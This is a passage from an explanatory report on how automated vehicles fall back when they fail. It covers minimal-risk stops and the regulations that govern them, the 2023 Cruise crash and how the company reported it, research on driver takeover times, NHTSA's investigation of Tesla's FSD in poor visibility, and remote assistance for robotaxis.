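| Brake hard | Strong brakes, and enough control to keep the car straight | A collision from behind, or injuries to passengers |

Driving to an exit 3 kilometres away at 15 metres a second takes 200 seconds. Pulling over might take 20 seconds, so driving to the exit leaves ten times as long for something else to fail. The extra risk may be reasonable if a side camera is dirty, but not if the brakes are losing pressure.

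A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, includes a five-level scale for choosing between such responses. At level 1, a car with a harmless fault keeps working until the end of its shift. At level 2, it finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot. At level 3, it pulls over. At level 4, it has lost part of its main driving system, so a secondary system slows it gradually and steers it away from places like junctions. At level 5, it has lost the main system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

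The scale ranks what the car can still do but doesn't account for what is around it. A car with perfect steering still can't safely pull over if a cyclist is beside it.

Hard braking can be the best response to an obstacle ahead, but it is a poor general fallback. NHTSA began investigating Cruise's cars for hard braking in December 2022. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a later recall, Cruise acknowledged that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a collision with a road user following closely.

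### A quiet street and a freeway lane

Depending on the road, the same stop can be a nuisance or deadly. The figures below are invented, except for the stopping distances, which are calculated from a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

| Car stopped in its lane for ten minutes | Quiet street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of approaching traffic | 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 67 mph (30 m/s) |
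| Distance an approaching driver needs to stop | 35 m | 120 m |
| Vehicles arriving in that lane | 10 | 250 |
| Chance of a collision if 1 driver in 10,000 reacts too late | 0.1% | 2.5% |

A collision is 25 times as likely on this freeway, and a vehicle that hits the stopped car at full speed has five times as much energy. In reality, a queue would soon form and protect the stopped car, but drivers could then hit the back of the queue. Passengers who get out would also be in far more danger on a freeway.

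A freeway shoulder is safer than a lane, but the car eventually has to leave it. At an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², it needs 12 seconds and 180 metres to reach 30 metres a second. If its sensors can't detect vehicles far behind, it may have to wait close to fast traffic for a tow truck.

*Automated vehicles* concludes that a car should not drive where it would have no acceptable place to stop, even if it can drive there well. This rule might exclude a long bridge without a shoulder. Alternatively, the paper suggests letting a damaged car drive a little further to a better stopping place, but the car would still need working sensors and steering to get there. A design domain based on safe stopping places would be smaller than one based on normal driving ability, and would exclude some of the most profitable roads.

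### A stop planned before the fault

A car whose main computer has just failed can't ask that computer to plan a stop. Some designs therefore keep a checked stop ready, as Nyberg and colleagues' contingency planner does. Zheng and colleagues credit a similar method to Pek and Althoff. With a separate backup computer, such a system could work as follows:

1. The main computer plans the next short stretch of driving and, from the end of that stretch, a path to a stop.
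2. It checks both against the reachable sets of other road users.
3. If both pass, the car begins the new stretch, and the backup computer stores the new stopping path in place of the old one.
4. If a later check fails or the main computer stops sending updates, the car follows the stored path.

The stored path gives the car's intended position and speed at each moment. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres to stop, so the path must cover at least that distance.

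A car can follow a planned stopping path without cameras or lidar, but only for a short distance. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel rotation and steering angle. If the car's heading is wrong by half a degree at the start, the car will be almost a metre off course after 113 metres. A two-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side, so it would leave its lane. From 30 mph, the stop takes 22 metres, and the same heading error puts the car about 20 centimetres off course.

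The backup computer also needs its own power and a way to control the brakes and steering, so a car can carry a second power supply, a second device to apply the brakes, and a second steering motor or set of motor windings. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, duplicates its braking and steering. Zheng and colleagues warn that duplication adds cost and weight, and that the logic for switching between units can also fail.

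The stopping path must also suit the equipment that still works. Researchers have computed paths for cars with weak power steering, which can't turn as sharply as usual. Others handle a failed sensor by placing imaginary obstacles in the area it covered, so the car avoids it.

Most of this work assumes that the car detects the fault promptly and correctly, but a camera can drift slowly out of alignment with no clear moment of failure. Stopping could also cause a collision if other people break the traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues find that few researchers have rigorously studied how the choice of fallback depends on perception, a dependence that is central to the Cruise crash.

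### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. It turns on its hazard lights and, unless the driver takes over, slows to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s².

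The original rules had the car stop in its own lane and limited the system to 60 km/h. From that speed, a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres. An amendment that took effect in 2023 allowed automated lane changes and raised the limit to 130 km/h. From that speed, the same stop takes 9 seconds and 163 metres, and the equipment has to keep working throughout.

Fully automated vehicles can't rely on a driver, so the European Union's rules for them, adopted in 2022 as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, with the same 4 m/s² braking target. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause is gone. A car with a poor view of its surroundings can easily meet the braking limit but may not be able to tell which place is safest.

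A broader UN regulation is coming. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it on June 24, 2026. It sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notice, dated July 30, 2026, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement, so the regulation won't bind robotaxi companies there. The forum adopted two regulations on automated driving that week. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive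 validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

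Cruise's filing contains reviews by the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines. He warns that Cruise commissioned both reviews and that parts of the technical one are blacked out.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
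| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, after the car has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres in front of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath |
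| 5.8 | Wheel-speed readings trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car sped up towards the woman because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan also showed that they might collide, but it checked only for conflicts with the car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

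Exponent's own figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it later struck her. Even moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 10 metres, plus a few more for the reaction time. Exponent also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Its conclusion that a typical human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported.

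### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or made it pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the response depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed in place.

The software used its tracking data from just before the collision to locate the impact. At that point, the woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software concluded that something had hit the car's side, which meant the car had to pull over.

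A second error was in the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the error led the software to reject the spot and drive on, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The car pulled over because it misjudged where the woman was, not because it failed to recognise her as a person. The software treated anything the car hit as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or another large object, so caution was already warranted. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the error falls under ISO 21448, the safety standard on intended functionality.

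The manoeuvre meant to make the car safe relied on the same tracking system that had just lost track of the woman. A separate fallback computer would have chosen the same manoeuvre from the same data. Duplicate brakes and steering would not have prevented the mistake, because they only make the car more reliable at carrying out the computer's commands.

The car had other evidence that something was wrong. The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The wheel sensors were more useful because they didn't depend on the view around the car. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. This took about four seconds of movement, but Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her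 as far as 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over makes sense only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. The car can't be that sure no one is trapped when there has been an impact and it has lost track of a person it last detected a few metres away. Even Exponent says an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

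A car that stays still can also cause problems. San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars blocking streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. On a freeway, a damaged car that stays in its lane may be hit again. The safest default after a collision therefore depends on the road, but the case for waiting is strong on a street with a 25 mph limit.

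Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles and about 39% at one per 10 million, so the true rate was probably nearer the higher one. At the estimated rates, a fleet that drove 200 million miles with this defect would average between 2 and 20 such crashes.

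### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew this before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings.

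Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and didn't correct that account once they had the full footage.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, according to the agency's *Consent Order*, although it sent the agency the full video on October 3. NHTSA requires the first report within a day of the company learning of such a crash and an update on the tenth day, and each must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise did not submit a report that mentioned the dragging until November 3, a month after the crash. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission from the first report to a paralegal who worked with little oversight, but Koopman notes that two senior employees had approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

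California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the pullover from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV said that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise had hindered its safety review by not mentioning it. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff.

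The state's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). In September 2024, NHTSA added a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to submit extra reports on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

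That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The woman had survived life-threatening injuries and reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

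## How does a car ask its driver to take over, and does it work?

When a self-driving car has someone in the driver's seat, its designers can make that person the fallback for situations the car can't handle. The car issues a takeover request, usually a message on a display with a sound or vibration. The request helps only if it comes early enough for the person to work out what is happening on the road and respond.

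### Who has to notice the problem?

A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road until the car requests a takeover. If the system mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it issues no request, and the driver may not be watching to catch the error.

In Level 2 cars, which UN Regulation 171 covers (EU text on EUR-Lex), drivers have to check for themselves whether they need to take over. Many of the alerts in these cars concern the driver, for instance when a cabin camera detects that the driver is looking at a phone. Some cars also warn that their sensors have become unreliable, which is useful, but the driver has to supervise the car without waiting for such a warning.

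Britain's Automated Vehicles Act calls the Level 3 signal a "transition demand". *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), a part of the Act, defines this as a demand that the person in charge take control by the end of a set period, but doesn't specify how long that period is.

### From the trigger to the stop

For Level 3 cars on motorways, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of event that require the driver to take over. A planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, is one the system knows about in advance. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, is likely to happen at some point but can't be foreseen for a particular trip. The system must also check itself continuously for failures and loss of sensor range.

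The system also has to confirm that the driver is available, from signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm this for 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within another 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, suspends films and games on its built-in displays, and keeps driving |
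| 4 seconds at the latest | Adds vibration if it was not already in use, and strengthens the warning |
| 10 seconds or more | Begins a controlled stop if the driver has not taken over |

The driver can end the request only by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by holding it while the system confirms that they are paying attention, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The rule therefore distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention, but a camera can confirm only where the driver is looking.

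### What ten seconds can cover

For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond, and needs another 163 metres to stop at the regulation's normal braking limit. The request must therefore start at least 524 metres before the exit, which is easy if the car's map is correct.

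Unplanned events are much harder. Suppose the car first recognises a row of cones 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, it reaches them in 5.5 seconds, well before the ten seconds are over. If it brakes at the normal limit, it has to start within about one second to stop in time. The car must therefore deal with the cones itself while it asks the driver to take over. The regulation requires it to keep managing the situation and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

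A takeover request thus lets the car end a drive that it can still control. It helps little when the car has only just detected an obstacle, and it doesn't help at all when the car hasn't detected the obstacle.

### Few Level 3 cars on sale

Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. In 2025, it raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a system for its 7 Series in 2024 that works at up to 60 km/h. But the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive.

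China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Fleet operators run these cars, so the approval did not put them on general sale. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a national list of self-driving vehicles, in addition to approval under Regulation 157.

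Level 2 is far more common. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, and NHTSA estimates that 3.2 million vehicles in the United States have it. So most drivers of cars that steer themselves are responsible for noticing the car's mistakes.

### How long do drivers take to respond?

*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of the evidence, is a meta-analysis of 129 studies, most of which used driving simulators. Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering or pedals. It averaged 2.72 seconds across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

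Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined the two. All three methods linked the same factors to slower responses:

- holding a phone or tablet
- doing another task that needs the eyes
- having had no earlier takeover in the experiment
- getting only a visual request, or none, instead of a sound or vibration
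- facing a less urgent situation

Age had no consistent effect. People often take longer when a takeover is less urgent because they have more time, so the average time is not a reliable measure of how quickly they can take over.

The slowest drivers matter more than the average for setting a time limit. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread. If the standard deviation were always half the average (an invented ratio), a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take 6 seconds when the average is 3 seconds, and 10 seconds when it is 5.

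*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. The 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator and took back control when they felt ready. When they had only been watching the road, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds. Some drivers would have taken longer than the ten seconds in the UN rule. An escalating alarm would probably have made them respond faster, but it might not have helped them drive better.

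### Fast hands and slow understanding

*Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) studied drivers who had been using a tablet when the car asked them to take over, either five or seven seconds before a hazard. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse. A short takeover time can therefore result from rushing the driver rather than from a good interface.

In a simulator study with 72 participants, Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016) found that surrounding traffic led to longer takeover times, closer approaches to other vehicles and more collisions. Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) had 80 drivers take over eight times each. The drivers performed worse when they had a mentally demanding task, when the request came late and when oncoming traffic was heavy. An automated system is also likely to need help in these conditions.

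A driver needs several seconds just to work out where the other cars are. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may therefore know that a car is nearby without knowing whether it is catching up.

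Steering takes longer to settle. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilise their position in the lane. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Drivers also did better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable times than when it switched off because they had looked away.

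Those drivers were in simulators and knew that no crash could hurt them. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) took 30 people onto public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a hidden person. When a takeover request came, participants first looked away from the road, at the instrument panel that displayed it. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving. A written request can therefore draw drivers' eyes away from the road just when they need to watch it, which is an argument for a sound and a very simple message.

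Drivers can fail to take over even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track study in which 106 people used a highly reliable supervised system. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Even though the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of the 76 drivers in the relevant groups (28%) crashed while looking at the object, expecting the car to deal with it.

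That result applies mainly to Level 2, since these drivers got no takeover request. It shows that a cabin camera and a steering-wheel sensor can both register a driver as attentive even when the driver isn't going to act. If the car had detected that it couldn't handle the situation, a takeover request would at least have warned them.

### Showing the doubt before the request

A takeover request changes the driver's role suddenly. Some researchers have tried a display that shows drivers how uncertain the system is, so that they can look up before the alarm sounds.

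Before there were Level 3 cars, Seppelt and Lee's *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007) tested a graphic that continuously showed drivers how close an adaptive cruise control was to its limits. In a simulator, the system failed either because the lead car braked harder than the system could match or because rain degraded its sensor. Drivers with the display switched the system off more appropriately than drivers without the display. They also braked faster and more consistently when the system's braking limit was exceeded, and had no collisions in those events.

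Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) applied the idea to more automated driving in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. One group of drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, and another group did not. Both groups did other tasks while the car drove and experienced high and low reliability. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before they would have hit something. They also seemed to understand the situation better, knew more about the system's fallibility, and trusted it more. These results support giving drivers early notice, but the study did not test a finely graded scale because the symbol was either on or off.

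Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display that showed the car's uncertainty on a continuous scale, using 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who saw the display took control faster when necessary than those who didn't. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the system less.

The two studies found opposite effects on trust, but the goal is for drivers to trust the system when it is working well and stop trusting it when it isn't. A later simulator study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), *Automation Transparency*, came closer to measuring this. While drivers did a visual search task, a display showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Eye tracking indicated that drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, and their takeovers were safer.

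Newer displays are meant to show what the car is uncertain about. *AR-CP* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) uses augmented reality to show the driver the results of conformal prediction. A label such as "cone or bollard" shows the driver where to look, unlike a rising number on the dashboard.

### The case against an uncertainty display

Reading a display takes attention. The heartbeat display that helped drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study also significantly raised their workload and made them worse at the search task. This matters at Level 3, where being free to do something else is most of what the customer pays for. At Level 2, the driver should be watching the road, so a display that attracts frequent glances takes attention away from the supervision it is meant to support. Kunze and colleagues later moved the signal to a strip of light and a vibrating seat, which drivers can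 notice without looking directly at them.

Drivers may also take a low reading as permission to look away. Helldin and colleagues regarded the extra time looking elsewhere as a benefit, because takeovers were faster too. That depends on the display giving warning when the system is about to fail. Suppose that drivers look away 40% of the time without a display and 60% with one, and that they miss every failure that occurs while they are looking away unless the display has warned them. Out of 100 failures:

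| Failures the display warns of | Missed without the display | Missed with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 6 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 48 |

On these invented figures, the display helps only if it warns of more than a third of failures. In a simulator, researchers can make the uncertainty rise before a failure. A real car's software may report low uncertainty when it is wrong, and the display would then reassure the driver when it should warn them.

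The table also assumes that drivers respond to every warning, which is unlikely if most warnings are false. Serious errors are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, as the calculation for unfamiliar objects showed. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people in a laboratory track a target while monitoring a system with automated help, and found that frequent false alarms hurt overall performance more than frequent misses did. False alarms made people slower to act on alarms and less willing to assume that all was well when there was no alarm. The task was not driving, but there is little reason to expect drivers to tolerate false alarms better.

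Scales are easy to misread, too. A driver may feel safe when a gauge shows a 99% chance that the next minute will pass without a serious error, but at that rate, if the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in an hour is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Colour may be harder to misread than numbers. When Kunze and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people to sort 11 kinds of visual signal by urgency, colour and animation gave the clearest order, and hue did best. But a driver who understands that red is more urgent than yellow still may not know whether yellow means "look up" or "take the wheel".

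The evidence favours showing drivers a few levels, each tied to a specific action, over a continuous gauge. But most of it comes from simulator sessions too short to show habituation to false alarms, which would take weeks of ordinary commuting to appear.

### Tesla's cameras in sun, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns a warning of this kind in cars people already own. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and alert the driver.

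On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October based on four crashes.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, as described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. According to TTNews, it could lead the agency to seek a recall.

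In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the software meant to report the problem depend on the same cameras, so both may fail in the same conditions.

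Even an attentive driver can do little with an alert that comes at the last moment. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 metres a second, needs the alert at least 5.2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road, as the law requires, might notice the glare without an alert. But a driver with sunglasses and a clean windscreen may see well and so not suspect that the cameras can't.

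Tesla told NHTSA that the updated version, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system. It believes that crashes may be missing from the count, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

### What the regulator wants to know

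On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla to report separately how long the software takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Engineers could use those figures to tell whether a late alert came from slow detection or from a decision to wait.

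According to the letter, a 2024 update also turned the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Takeover studies suggest that both changes would make the message easier to miss, because sound speeds up responses and colour conveys urgency. Tesla may have had a reason, such as too many alerts in harmless conditions, and NHTSA asks for that reason and for any tests of the effect on drivers. It also asks for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the camera-failure software. Those counts would show how many more misses Tesla accepted to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

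The agency also asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understands about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public.

The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks whether they match what the system can do. In one, Tesla's account on X said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked about texting while driving with FSD, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Such statements matter for takeovers because they shape what drivers expect the car to handle. The test-track drivers who crashed with their eyes open did so even though they had been told that the car had limits.

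### Tesla's reply

Most of Tesla's reply is confidential. Tesla sent its first answers in December 2024 with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which asked the agency to keep the marked material secret permanently. That material includes Tesla's analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla argued that competitors could use the material and that "nefarious actors" could use it to damage the brand. In March 2026, Tesla asked for similar treatment of data on eight incidents in another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

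During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. Even if the method works as Tesla described, it addresses only glare. Thick fog or dust blocks light before it reaches the camera, and better processing can recover only the information in the light that gets through.

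Tesla's broader defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, as FIPA's *tesla granted more time in us investigation into its self driving tech* reports in connection with a separate investigation. That accurately describes a Level 2 driver's duty, but it doesn't show whether the warning works. Tesla has presumably accepted that drivers sometimes need a warning, since it installed one.

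Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week before that, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to September 23. The eight requests include those for the full list of driver alerts, the changes meant to reduce false alarms, the crash data and the material on photon counting. The answer about the yellow message and the missing chime was still due on August 12. NHTSA has not yet published a finding from its engineering analysis on whether the warning is defective.

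## How does a driverless car ask remote staff for help, and what goes wrong?

A driverless taxi has no driver to receive a takeover request, so its operator employs remote staff to answer questions from the software. In remote assistance, the car still controls steering and braking, and its software determines how to use the answer. This can fail when too few staff are free to answer or when an answer is wrong. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent more questions than its staff could answer promptly. About three weeks later, a Waymo staff member in Michigan gave a car in Austin the wrong answer.

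### From a question to an answer

Much of what is public about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. They describe roughly the same steps:

1. The software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example.
2. The company's system assigns the request to a free agent. Waymo's agents have to pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it.
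3. The agent examines the scene. According to Waymo (2024), its agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers a question, approves a plan that the car has proposed, or suggests a different path.
5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.

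The car's perception software produces the 3D picture, so a cone that the software has missed won't appear in the picture. The agent might still spot the cone in the video.

Cars behave differently while they wait for an answer, depending on the situation. Waymo told Markey that its cars continue to make their own driving decisions and resolve most questions before an agent answers. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits for the answer. Motional's cars have usually stopped or are moving very slowly by the time they ask. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also meant to find a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection.

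Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously, so when a car is confident but wrong, it doesn't request help and no agent is watching to catch the mistake. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to a related limit of remote supervision when a car or the public needs urgent help.

Remote staff also deal with crashes. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car braked but hit a 9-year-old girl who had run into the road in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, so a person was involved before the car moved again, unlike in the Cruise crash. However, Waymo's letter says that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an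 agent's confirmation, and it describes no exception for collisions with people.

### Advice or driving?

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates using live video. Any delay in the connection makes the car respond late, which is dangerous at speed. If the video and commands together take 0.3 seconds, the car travels 9 metres during that delay at 67 mph, compared with 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

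Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely. They may do so only as a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. More often, they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, or change its destination. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

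Waymo calls everything else its agents do advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the distinction between advice and remote driving, arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He cares more about whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The distinction helps in judging network delays, since a car that controls its own brakes can wait half a second for advice. It helps much less in judging responsibility, because an agent who never touches the controls can still determine whether a car moves.

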